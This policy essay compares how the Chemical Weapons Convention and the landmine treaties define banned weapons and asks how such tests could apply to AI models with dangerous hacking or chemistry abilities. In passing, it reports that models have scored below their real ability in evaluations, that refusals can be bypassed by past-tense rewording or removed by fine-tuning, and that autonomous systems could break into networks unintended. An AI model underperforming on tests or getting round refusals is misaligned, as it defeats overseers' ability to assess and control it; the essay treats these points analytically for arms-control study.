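# How treaties define what they ban when the danger lies in software: chemical weapons, landmines, autonomous weapons and AI

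## What a treaty definition must do, and why software makes it harder

In a prohibition treaty, states promise not to make, keep or use a certain kind of weapon. The drafters have to define the weapon because every promise in the treaty, and any later accusation that a state has broken one, depends on the definition. Most definitions now in force deal with objects. An inspector at a missile base can count and measure the missiles, which remain missiles between inspections.

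An inspector can learn much less about intended use from an AI model than from a physical weapon. A programmer can use a model to repair a payroll program, and someone else can use the same model, stored in an identical file, to break into a hospital's network. States that wanted to ban the break-in but allow the repair would have to decide whether the treaty should name the file, the break-in, or perhaps the training that produced the file.

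### The parts of a prohibition

A ban defines what it covers, which acts it forbids, which exceptions it allows, and what evidence would show a breach. A treaty may do little if its drafters get even one of these wrong.

Treaties usually list the acts they forbid. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), states may not develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons, or transfer them to anyone, directly or indirectly. Each verb covers something the others leave out. A state that promised only not to use a weapon could still stockpile it, and a state that promised only not to produce it could still buy it. The convention also forbids its parties to help or encourage anyone else to do what it bans, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help or encourage other states to get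 nuclear weapons.

Drafters of AI treaties have begun to borrow these verbs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty on AI that would far outperform people, and its first article forbids states to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" such a system. The words "seek to" make the attempt itself a breach, which matters if it would be too late to object once an attempt had succeeded.

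Drafters can list exceptions separately or build them into the definition. The Chemical Weapons Convention builds them in through its general purpose criterion, under which every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder keeps it for permitted purposes. States that give up a weapon also want some evidence that their rivals have done the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that countries could be more cautious about AI if they knew that their adversaries were not cutting corners. Weapons made of metal or chemicals tend to leave a physical signature, a trace that an inspector or a satellite can detect, such as a factory, a residue or a silo.

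### Catching too much and too little

A city that wants to prevent firework injuries might ban "any device containing black powder". Lawyers would call this ban over-inclusive because it covers things it should allow, such as model rockets and the muskets used in historical re-enactments. It is also under-inclusive, meaning that it misses things it should ban, because shops can still sell firecrackers packed with flash powder, a different mixture that causes many of the injuries. Making the ban stricter or looser would reduce one error but worsen the other, so the city has to define what it bans by some property other than black powder.

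Attempts to define AI in law have had the same problem. In 2021 the European Commission proposed to regulate "AI systems", which it defined as software that was developed with any technique on an attached list and could produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), by teachers of AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, concluded that this wording would classify almost all software as AI. The EU changed the definition before adopting the law.

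An earlier and more general review, *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), compared existing definitions of AI with the usual requirements for a legal definition. It found them highly over-inclusive and vague, and some of them under-inclusive as well. Many measure AI against human intelligence, the meaning of which is itself disputed. The review concluded that any definition of "AI" will have these faults. Vagueness is harder to manage in a treaty than in other law, because courts can settle borderline cases one at a time, while the parties to a treaty often have no court that all of them must obey, and each can read a vague word in its own favour. Drafters would do better to name a narrower property than "AI", though finding one is most of the difficulty.

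A narrower property such as "able to attack computer networks" runs into the problem of dual use, meaning that one thing can serve both harmless and harmful ends. Defenders and attackers both have to find a program's flaws. The American company Anthropic met this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presented as its most capable model to date. The company gave the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. It also graded requests. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the system card's chapter on hacking, searching for vulnerabilities counts as "dual use", with frequent harmless uses, while writing a working attack counts as "high risk dual use", with some harmless uses and the potential for serious damage. Anthropic planned to block most high-risk requests in later models for the general public,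 and it set up a programme through which verified defenders could keep working.

A company can run such a scheme because it sees the requests and can ask customers who they are. Treaty drafters do not have that information when they have to give the model itself a single classification that applies to every user.

### What an AI model is

The core of an AI model is a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Each number sets the strength of one connection in a network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer sets the weights by running a training program that shows the network billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare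 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research to which more than 100 experts contributed.

What the model has learned is spread across the whole file of weights, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. An inspector who obtained the weights could therefore confirm that they were a large AI model, but would not find a separate part that held the ability to attack networks.

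Further training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. A developer, or anyone else who has the weights, can continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which is known as fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models also became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, which the researchers had not asked for. Yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. People can also use fine-tuning to remove the refusals that a developer trained into a model, or to pass skills from one model to another. Some teams have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model had written.

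On its own, a model only produces output, mostly text. It can act in the world when engineers connect it to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a command line, through surrounding software called scaffolding. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scaffolding can matter. It reports a test of hacking skill on 41 known and already repaired flaws in the engine that runs web pages in browsers such as Chrome. In the standard set-up, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine through 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so through any. One rival succeeded on 2 of the 41, but only inside a proprietary scaffold. Two successes are few, but they show that whether this rival counts as able to take control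 of the engine depends on software outside the model.

The instructions a user gives at the time also affect what a model does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and observed multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. These were controlled trials in which staff had explicitly told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. Small changes of wording can matter too. Researchers have got past a model's refusals by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A user can also give a model more computing power while it works on an answer, which improves results on hard problems, so a model's effective ability can keep rising after training ends.

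If a treaty bans the weights, it bans the payroll repair along with the break-in. If it instead bans the whole assembly of weights, tools and instructions that carries out a break-in, a handful of people can put that assembly together in an afternoon and take it apart the same day, and on most days of the year nobody in the country possesses it. Drafters may be able to live with one of these errors, but they have to choose which.

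### Cheap copies and unplanned abilities

A second missile costs roughly as much as the first and needs the same factory. A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but copying it costs about as much as copying any other large file. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Hosting sites can remove a published model but not the copies on private computers, and Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible. Weights that a company keeps private could also leak or be stolen, although as of December 2025 no theft had been publicly confirmed.

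Several verbs in the older treaties are hard to apply to software because it can be copied. "Stockpiling" means little when one copy is as good as a thousand. A state can "transfer" a model and still have it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to destroy their weapons, but the destruction of a file is hard to demonstrate, because deleting one copy does not prove that no others remain.

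Defining a ban by intention is also difficult, because an AI model's dangerous skills, unlike a missile's range, may be unintended. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its hacking skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. That is plausible, since a model that can read code closely enough to repair it has much of the skill an attacker needs.

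The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) doubts this account. It suggests, as a suspicion from outside the company, that the skill came from explicit training, in which the developer rewards the model for success. If the newsletter is right, a treaty ban on building models *in order to* attack networks would have missed Mythos Preview. If the essay is right, the ban would have caught it, provided that inspectors could see the training records.

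Treaty drafters should expect surprises from AI models. Bengio and colleagues conclude that even developers often find it difficult to predict which abilities a model will acquire. An evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can hardly show that the model is unable to. The result depends on the examples and wording the testers chose, and in experiments some models have scored below their real ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore says that its agreement must also prevent anyone from creating superintelligence by accident. A promise not to "seek" superintelligence would not be enough for that.

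### Five kinds of test

Drafters have a fairly small stock of ways to define what they ban, and the firework city could have used any of them.

A purpose test bans or allows a thing according to its intended use. Under this test, the city would ban black powder kept for making firecrackers but allow the powder in the re-enactor's musket. A design test depends on what a thing was built to do, so the city would ban devices built to explode for show. A capability test depends only on what a thing can do, whatever its maker or owner intended. A ban on anything that can burn a bystander ten metres away would cover fireworks of every mixture, but also a sailor's distress flare.

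A conduct rule prohibits an act, such as lighting a firework inside the city limits, but not possession. Finally, the city could set a threshold, using something measurable as a proxy for a danger that is hard to measure. For example, it could ban every device with more than five grams of powder. For AI, the usual proxy is the amount of computing power used in training. This is easier to define than "dangerous", but it is only a proxy, and a weaker one now that models also improve with extra computing power at the time of use.

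The tests also require different evidence. For a purpose test, an inspector needs to know about people and their plans, and for a design test, about the maker. She can test capability herself if she has the item. A breach of a conduct rule is an event that someone has to notice. A threshold needs a reliable measurement, and it is much easier to weigh five grams of powder than to measure a training run in another country.

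### Three treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, has 193 member states. One other state has signed but not ratified the convention, and three have done neither. The convention uses a purpose test to define chemical weapons.

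The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, often called the Ottawa Convention, opened for signature on 3 December 1997. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls these weapons "victim-activated", meaning that the victim sets them off, and the treaty defines them mainly by design. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) counts 122 signatures in 1997 and notes that China, Russia and the United States never joined. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow early in 2026. All five cited Russia's war on Ukraine. The treaty had 162 parties by June 2026, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*. Ukraine is still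 a party but has indicated that it is suspending the treaty.

The third is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, or CCW, which has 128 parties. The UN's *Final report* (2025) on a meeting of the parties gives the treaty's full title, which refers to weapons "Deemed to be Excessively Injurious or to Have Indiscriminate Effects". Talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, take place under the CCW in Geneva. In September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, reported a working description of these weapons based on what they can do. The group calls it a "characterization" because it is not yet a legal definition.

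## The purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* contains long lists of poisons, but its definition of a chemical weapon, in Article II, does not include them. The definition starts from a category so broad that it covers the contents of most chemical plants and many of the products in an average garden shed.

### How Article II works

The Convention defines a "toxic chemical" as any chemical that acts on life processes in a way that "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals", whatever its origin or method of manufacture. This part of the definition is a capability test, which chlorine, rat poison, anaesthetics and tear gas all meet. The Convention also covers precursors, meaning any reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical.

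Article II classes all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". In effect, these chemicals are weapons by default, and the holder has the burden of showing that their purpose is permitted.

Paragraph 9 sorts the permitted purposes into four groups. Peaceful purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. Protective purposes are those directly related to defence against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, so an army laboratory may make a little nerve agent to test its gas masks. Military purposes are permitted if they do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as using a very toxic rocket fuel for thrust. The last group, law enforcement, includes domestic riot control and covers the tear gas that police forces keep.

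Even when the holder's purpose is permitted, the exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". An inspector cannot see what the holder intends, but she can compare the stated purpose with the types and quantities of chemicals held, and sometimes the comparison will show that the statement is false.

This rule is known as the general purpose criterion, though the treaty does not use that name. Article II also applies design tests, which cover munitions and devices "specifically designed" to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. Because chemicals, munitions and equipment count as chemical weapons "together or separately", an empty shell designed to carry sarin is a chemical weapon.

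### Chlorine in a waterworks and chlorine in a shell

A city of one million people, each using 250 litres of water a day, must treat 250,000 cubic metres daily. At a dose of two grams per cubic metre, its waterworks needs 500 kilograms of chlorine a day, or 15 tonnes for a month. These figures are round but realistic. If inspectors find 15 tonnes in ordinary industrial cylinders, the type and the quantity both fit the stated purpose.

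If inspectors find 1,500 tonnes, the waterworks has enough for more than eight years, and its managers will have to explain why they hold so much. If inspectors find only 200 kilograms, but in mortar shells, the quantity is modest but the type is incriminating, because mortar shells have no use in water treatment.

An annex to the convention limits each state to one tonne in total of the chemicals on Schedule 1, the strictest list, which covers the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin and VX. The state may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Besides its one main small-scale facility, it may make up to ten kilograms a year for protective purposes at one other site. A research laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year need not declare its production. These limits turn "consistent with such purposes" into figures that inspectors can check by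 reading records and weighing stocks.

The check can fail when a weapon looks like an industrial product. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two industrial cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Before the attack, the cylinders would have looked like those used by waterworks.

### What the schedules are for

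The convention has three schedules, or lists, of chemicals subject to inspection. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, says drafters chose the chemicals based on their toxicity, their history of use in war and their commercial usefulness. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Listing a chemical creates duties to declare it and to admit inspectors. Article II describes the listed chemicals as those "identified for the application of verification measures". Under OPCW guidance, any chemical intended for chemical weapons purposes is a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed.

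People often confuse the convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, with its definition of a chemical weapon. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, for instance, gives chlorine as an example of a harmful chemical that the convention does not cover, then adds that the convention forbids using it to harm people. Chlorine is not on any schedule, but the purpose criterion in the definition covers it fully.

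The distinction mattered in March 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret late in the Cold War. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. No schedule listed the Novichoks, so the treaty would not have covered the poison if it had defined chemical weapons only by its schedules. Under Article II, the poison was a chemical weapon because assassination is not a permitted purpose.

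In November 2019 the member states agreed by consensus to add the Novichoks to Schedule 1. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of them, and Russia proposed one more compound like them and a separate group of nerve agents called carbamates. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and were the first that members had made to the lists of chemicals. From that date the limits on Schedule 1 holdings and the duty to declare applied to Novichoks, but the ban on using them as weapons had applied since 1997.

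### An older formula

The purpose test comes from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose parties promised never to hold microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A list of banned agents would have worked badly, because a vaccine factory can grow the same germ as a weapons laboratory. The chemical treaty's negotiators kept the condition on types and quantities, added an explicit reference to intention, and specified the permitted purposes.

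A closed list of banned chemicals that included chlorine and phosgene would have outlawed a good part of the chemical industry, while one that left them out would have legalised two of the main gases of the First World War. Anyone could also have evaded the ban by inventing a chemical that was not on the list. *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (1994), an editorial in a bulletin edited by Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, calls the purpose criterion the heart of the convention because it covers even toxic chemicals that nobody has yet discovered, while protecting the legitimate uses of all toxic chemicals.

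The drawback of the purpose test is that a state can argue about purposes, and the editorial was mostly about that. The convention does not define "law enforcement". The editors asked whose law it meant, who could enforce it and where. They also noted that states must disclose the names of the chemicals they hold for riot control, but not of those they hold for other kinds of law enforcement. They traced the ambiguity to a deadline in August 1992. Some governments had wanted room for disabling chemicals beyond ordinary police use, one had wanted to go on executing prisoners with toxic chemicals, and the vague phrase allowed all sides to sign.

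### Tear gas, and a theatre in Moscow

The convention defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects, which wear off soon after exposure ends. It separately forbids their use "as a method of warfare". An American negotiator told the Senate in 1994 that, for this reason, riot control agents were not chemical weapons. On his reading, a state could stockpile any number of tear-gas bombs if it never used them in war. The argument has some merit, since the separate prohibition seems redundant if the general definition already covers tear gas.

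Chayes, Meselson and Smith rejected this reading in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, a paper that went into the record of a Senate hearing in 1996. They argued that anything that disables a person for a short time causes "temporary incapacitation", so every riot control agent is a toxic chemical and the criterion applies to it. In their account, the drafters added the separate prohibition to avoid repeating an old dispute. The United States had long maintained that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war, did not cover tear gas.

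They tested their reading on a stockpile of 105-millimetre howitzer shells filled with a riot control agent. The shells have no peaceful use, and police do not disperse crowds with howitzers. An army might justify a few shells for training soldiers to work in contaminated air, but not a stockpile, and every other military use relies on the gas. The shells are therefore chemical weapons, and the state must declare and destroy them, although the same substance is lawful in a police hand grenade. This seems the better reading because it relies on the convention's words without adding an exemption.

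The dispute continues. Marc-Michael Blum, in a compendium from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025), cites Russia's alleged use of tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine. Chloropicrin is listed in Schedule 3, so it cannot qualify as a riot control agent.

In October 2002 about 40 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. On the fourth day Russian forces pumped an aerosol into the hall and stormed it. Officials said the aerosol was a derivative of fentanyl, a strong painkiller that slows breathing. More than 120 hostages died, almost all of them from the drug and the poor medical care that followed.

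The case is awkward under Article II. The operation was domestic, the hostage-takers were criminals, nobody seriously doubts that the purpose was to end the siege, and the quantity was what the building required. The remaining question is whether the chemical was of a type that fits law enforcement. Chayes and his co-authors had proposed that, apart from chemicals used to carry out a court's sentence, only riot control agents fit. A drug that goes on suppressing breathing after exposure ends would fail their test, but governments did not agree on that test. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018) still described differing interpretations of whether, and when, police could use incapacitating agents, while treating their use in armed conflict as absolutely prohibited.

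States then tried to settle the question with a draft that had 32 sponsors in March 2021, according to Russia's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021). It had more than 50 by the end of November, according to Switzerland's *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021). On 1 December the member states adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Under this decision, spraying drugs that act on the brain and nerves is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. A practical reason for singling out aerosols is that people in one room breathe in very different amounts, and the gap between a dose that stuns and a dose that kills can be small.

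The vote was 85 to 10, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* (2021), which cited the US State Department. The department said that countries could no longer hide offensive work "under the guise" of law enforcement. Russia voted against, and its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained to TASS that the decision did not name the chemicals it was meant to ban and that about 10,000 such substances were in use in farming, medicine and elsewhere.

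Shulgin's complaint overlooks that the decision restricts only a way of using the drugs, so a hospital may still keep fentanyl. Russia had a better argument about procedure. In a 2020 paper that Dando (2020) quotes, it had called for agreed definitions and an amendment of Article II itself. If the treaty was ambiguous, an amendment would have been the cleaner solution, but it would have been nearly impossible because a single negative vote can defeat one. A decision on how to read the treaty needs only two-thirds of the votes cast. The supporters therefore sought a decision, and a few states dissent from the resulting majority reading.

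### Can anyone inspect an intention?

One objection to the purpose test is that it is sound in principle but inspectors cannot apply it, because governments that plan to poison people do not label the chemicals with that purpose.

The condition on types and quantities removes much of the difficulty of proving purpose. Blum points out that state programmes become harder to hide as they grow. An army that wants to fight with chemicals has to fill and store special munitions and train its troops, which leaves physical evidence that fits no permitted purpose. The purpose criterion is also useful without an inspector. After the Salisbury attack, the use of Novichok was enough to show a prohibited purpose, so nobody had to prove separately what its makers had intended.

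Quantity is weaker evidence of purpose when the amounts are small. Grams or kilograms are enough for an assassination, and by Blum's account production on that scale is easy to hide. A state could also run a front company that claims to develop medicines. Protective research can provide cover too, because a scientist who makes 50 grams of nerve agent to test an antidote does the same chemistry as one who makes it to kill. Inspectors would then have to rely on other evidence, such as who pays the laboratory and whether it publishes. A later section covers how much inspections can establish. For AI, the difficulty of inferring purpose is general rather than limited to small amounts.

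### The test applied to an AI model

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for controlling AI, arguing that it works even where harmful use is hard to tell from legitimate use. It works for chemical plants largely because the types and quantities of chemicals must be consistent with a permitted purpose, so the comparison depends on finding an equivalent requirement for software.

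Suppose a treaty copied Article II and classed every AI model able to attack computer networks as a weapon unless its holder intended it for permitted purposes. A company with such a model says it is for repairing customers' code. Counting copies would not help check that claim, because files are easy to copy.

For AI tools, the nearest equivalent of a quantity, such as the 1,500 tonnes at the waterworks, is the amount and pattern of use. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, lists possible signs that someone is misusing AI tools for chemistry, including unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new precursors with no commercial or research reason. These signs appear only in the records of whoever runs the model. Once a developer has published the model weights, each user can run a private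 copy and choose what records to keep.

The condition on types carries over better. What a developer trained a model to do, and which tools it connected, can contradict its stated purpose. A payroll firm that had fine-tuned its model on thousands of worked examples of break-ins would have trouble explaining why, like the waterworks with the mortar shells, but a security firm could easily explain the same training.

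Under paragraph 8 of Article II, a plant can count as a weapons plant if it makes a chemical that could serve as a weapon and that has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country where the plant is. The drafters treated the size of peaceful demand as evidence of purpose. An AI treaty could use the same test. Demand for general models that find flaws in code is enormous, while demand for a model that specialises in improving nerve agents hardly exists outside a few laboratories working on protection against chemical weapons. The test would therefore cover the specialised model but not the general ones.

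The general model may be the more dangerous of the two, and its dangerous skill may be a side effect, as the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview perhaps was. The Convention has a rule for side effects in chemical production. A plant does not count as a chemical weapons production facility if the dangerous chemical is an unavoidable by-product, makes up no more than 3 per cent of total output, and the plant is open to declaration and inspection. A plant with an output of 5,000 tonnes may therefore produce up to 150 tonnes of the chemical. No similar limit can be set for a model, because nobody can measure its hacking skill as a share of its total abilities.

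Applying the purpose test to AI would also raise the question of whose purpose counts. A drum of chlorine has one holder at a time. If a waterworks sells it to a poisoner, the poisoner's purpose is now the one that matters, and the seller answers for the transfer. An AI company and its users, by contrast, all have the model at once. The company and nearly all its customers may have good intentions while one customer plans an attack. If one bad intention made the model a weapon, every widely used model would be a weapon. If only the company's intention counted, the definition would not cover the attacker.

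Attaching the purpose to each request avoids both results, but it turns the treaty into a conduct rule, which regulates acts. Someone still has to judge the requests. Blum gives the example of a user who asks an AI system how to cover farmland with as little pesticide as possible. The system cannot easily tell a farmer from a terrorist who wants to spread a chemical agent, because the best answer is the same for both. Legislators who write purpose into cybercrime law face a similar problem.

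A purpose test also has trouble when nobody intended the harm. The OPCW's working group describes systems that pursue a broad goal for long periods and try many routes to it with little human guidance. If such a system broke into a network while pursuing a harmless goal, neither its developer nor its user would have intended the break-in. Article II does not provide for this case, since chemicals do not choose their own uses. Drafters could copy its default, so that a dangerous ability counts as a weapon unless the developer can show a permitted purpose for *that ability*. The burden of proof should fall on the developer, although developers of general models could easily claim "software security" as the purpose.

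### Software that designs toxic molecules

In one case AI already comes close to the convention's subject. Researchers at an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, worked with a Swiss government laboratory and King's College London on a thought experiment published in 2022. The company's software invented candidate drugs and scored them, normally giving lower scores to molecules it predicted to be toxic. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead and steered the search towards the nerve agent VX. The software produced 40,000 molecules, some with a predicted toxicity above that of VX. The team kept the list secret.

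How alarming this is depends on how much of the work of making a weapon is design. Blum notes that former possessor states produced and stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities, which suggests that a usable weapon needs much more than toxicity. A group with few resources would do better with a known poison. He thinks AI is more likely to help with other steps than with design, such as dispersal or finding a synthetic route that avoids controlled ingredients.

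The software is almost certainly not a chemical weapon under Article II. It is not a toxic chemical or a precursor, and neither is a molecule that exists only in a file. It is not "equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment" of chemical munitions, though a program written to aim them might be. It is also not a production facility, which the convention defines by the materials that would flow through it.

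The convention does cover some uses of the software. It forbids states to "develop" chemical weapons, and Blum concludes that a programme to develop them breaches it whether or not AI supports the work. States must also declare laboratories that they have used primarily for weapons development since 1946, which could include a computing centre. The convention forbids helping anyone "in any way" to do what it bans, so a state that handed design software to another state's weapons programme would be in breach. A company that publishes such software for chemists in general would presumably not breach the convention, even if a poisoner downloads it.

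The 2022 experiment seems to fall within the permitted purposes, as research or as protection. The OPCW may soon do something similar, since its working group recommended using AI to map the chemicals around known warfare agents and to look for new routes to them, including routes that start from unlisted ingredients. A weapons designer would run the same searches. Ghionis (2025), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, a speech to the OPCW's members, warned that some uses of AI may blur the line between permitted and prohibited activities, and these searches look like an example. A laboratory that makes nerve agent for protective research has to stay under ten kilograms or one tonne, but protective research on a computer has no such limit, and generating 40,000 molecules is no more suspicious than generating 400.

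The criterion is easy to apply once someone makes the molecule, but even then the maker may not know what it is for. Some automated laboratories now take orders over the internet from customers who never handle the ingredients or equipment. Such a laboratory could hold a toxic chemical whose purpose only the customer knew. One possible remedy the working group lists is for vendors of design software to verify a customer's identity and, where appropriate, affiliation and stated purpose before giving access to advanced functions.

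## The design test in the landmine treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a waterworks hold tonnes of chlorine because the chlorine is for treating water. The Mine Ban Treaty (the Ottawa Convention of 1997) makes few exceptions for purpose. A member state may not lay anti-personnel mines even to guard a hospital. It may keep a small number for training people to find and clear mines, and several governments declared in 1997 that one or two thousand would be enough. Apart from that exception, whether the treaty bans a mine depends on how it was designed, and governments have argued since 1997 about what that means.

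### One word in two treaties

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the CCW's protocol on mines, defines an anti-personnel mine as one that is "primarily designed" to explode when a person is present, comes close or touches it, and that will incapacitate, injure or kill at least one person. Article 2 of the Mine Ban Treaty, adopted sixteen months later, has the same definition without "primarily".

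The protocol lets an army use the mines it defines if ordinary detectors can find them, and if they either destroy and disable themselves after a time or lie in a marked, fenced and guarded area. The treaty bans the mines it defines, so a government has much more to gain under the treaty from showing that a doubtful mine falls outside the definition.

A Swedish mine shows what "primarily" could have let through. The mine was meant to deter aircraft from landing on an airfield and was set off by a tripwire, according to *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, a fact sheet from Landmine Monitor, the research project of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL). A mechanic walking across the airfield could also have triggered it. If the definition had included "primarily", Sweden could have argued that the main target was aircraft. The International Committee of the Red Cross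 (ICRC) opposed the word because it feared this kind of excuse, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* by Maslen and Herby (1998), two members of its delegation.

In 1996, Germany and more than 20 other states said that "primarily" only made clear that a mine for use against vehicles does not count as an anti-personnel mine just because it carries a device to stop people from lifting it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* records some version of this understanding from 16 states, including China and Israel. Pakistan instead took "primarily" to exclude anti-tank mines that use an anti-personnel mine as their fuse, as long as they do not explode on contact with a person. If a total ban had used this word, each party could have declared its own meaning for it.

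Austria, which drafted the Mine Ban Treaty, deleted "primarily" in its second draft of March 1997 and stated explicitly the exception that Germany and the others had taken the word to imply. At the final conference in Oslo that September, the United States asked for another exception for systems that scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines from the same canister, and Australia asked for one for mines whose effects would reach only combatants. The conference refused both requests, Australia's partly because delegates knew of no such mine. Refusing was easier in Oslo than in the CCW because the Oslo rules allowed a two-thirds vote, while CCW states negotiate by consensus.

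Delegates did accept another Australian proposal, that the ban should cover devices improvised or adapted to work as anti-personnel mines. A speaker for the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2019), who had attended the talks, recalled that this was not contentious. An insurgent who wires a pressure plate to a cooking pot full of explosive has therefore "designed" a mine, as a factory does.

### Mines that resist lifting

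Soldiers can often clear an anti-tank mine by hand, since a person's weight does not normally set it off. Armies therefore fit some of these mines with an anti-handling device, which explodes the mine when somebody tampers with it. Such a mine can explode on contact with a person, so the treaty might have banned it without an exception in Article 2. Under that exception, a mine designed to explode under a vehicle "as opposed to a person" does not count as an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device.

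The negotiators then had to decide what counts as tampering. According to Landmine Monitor, Britain proposed on 4 September 1997 to include devices that fire when someone tries to "tamper with or otherwise disturb" the mine. That wording could have exempted a mine that explodes when a child stumbles over it. Norway wanted "intentionally" before "disturb", with support from Canada, Belgium, Chile and others, and Britain accepted the next day. Several states invoked what Maslen and Herby call the "doctrine of the innocent act". If a mere touch can set off a device, it does not qualify for the exception and the treaty bans the mine.

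The mine's lawfulness thus depends on what its victim has to be doing to set it off. An engineer who lifts it knows what he is handling, unlike a farmer who trips over it. An inspector cannot know what a future victim will intend, but she can measure how hard somebody has to push, pull or tilt the device before it fires, although the drafters did not specify how hard that should be.

### Judging a mine by its label or its trigger

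Some anti-vehicle mines have triggers sensitive enough for a person on foot to set off. A tripwire fires the mine when pulled, a breakwire when snapped, and a tilt rod, which is an upright pole, when a passing tank pushes it over. Croatia has stocked mines with tilt rods that need a force of only 1.3 to 1.7 kilograms, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006). Germany told the CCW states in 2003 that a tripwire fires at a pull of one to four kilograms, and that nobody could design a breakwire or tilt rod that a person would not, within reason, set off.

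Human Rights Watch counted 24 parties that thought the Mine Ban Treaty bans any mine a person can set off unintentionally, whatever its label. Denmark, France, Japan and the United Kingdom thought the treaty does not apply to anti-vehicle mines. ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006) collects their arguments. France said defining a weapon by its effects rather than its design is contrary to international law. Britain objected that "designed to" does not mean "capable of", since a person could set off almost any munition in some rare circumstance, and it called "function as" vague.

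New Zealand answered that the literal reading would let a state lay very sensitive mines and defend itself by saying it had meant them for vehicles. The ICRC argued that it would be absurd to bar a state from killing a person on foot with a small charge but let it do so with the much larger charge of an anti-tank mine. It also argued that if a person can easily set off a mine, that is a result of its "design", a word that in its view refers to neither the maker's intent nor the label.

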